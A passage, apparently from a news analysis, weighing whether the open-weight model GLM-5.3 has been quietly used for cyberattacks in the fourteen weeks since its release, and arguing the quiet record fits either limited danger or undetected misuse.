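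Lambert's point is good evidence against the most alarming predictions. If criminals had quickly used the model to steal passwords from millions of Firefox users, somebody would have noticed, even without knowing which model the criminals used. The point is much weaker evidence about quieter attacks. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with Z.ai, and victims rarely learn what software an intruder used. Even Hugging Face, which had a long log of the attack on it, couldn't on its own identify the model used.

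Fourteen weeks is also a short time for criminals to build tools around a new model, since Epoch AI's researchers needed $100,000 and considerable preparation. Defenders have had the same 14 weeks, and some of the flaws that GLM-5.3 could have exploited in September no longer exist. If there are still no serious attacks after a year in which open models have kept improving, the warnings will look exaggerated. For now, the record could mean either that the model is less dangerous than its test scores suggest or that its worst users haven't been caught.
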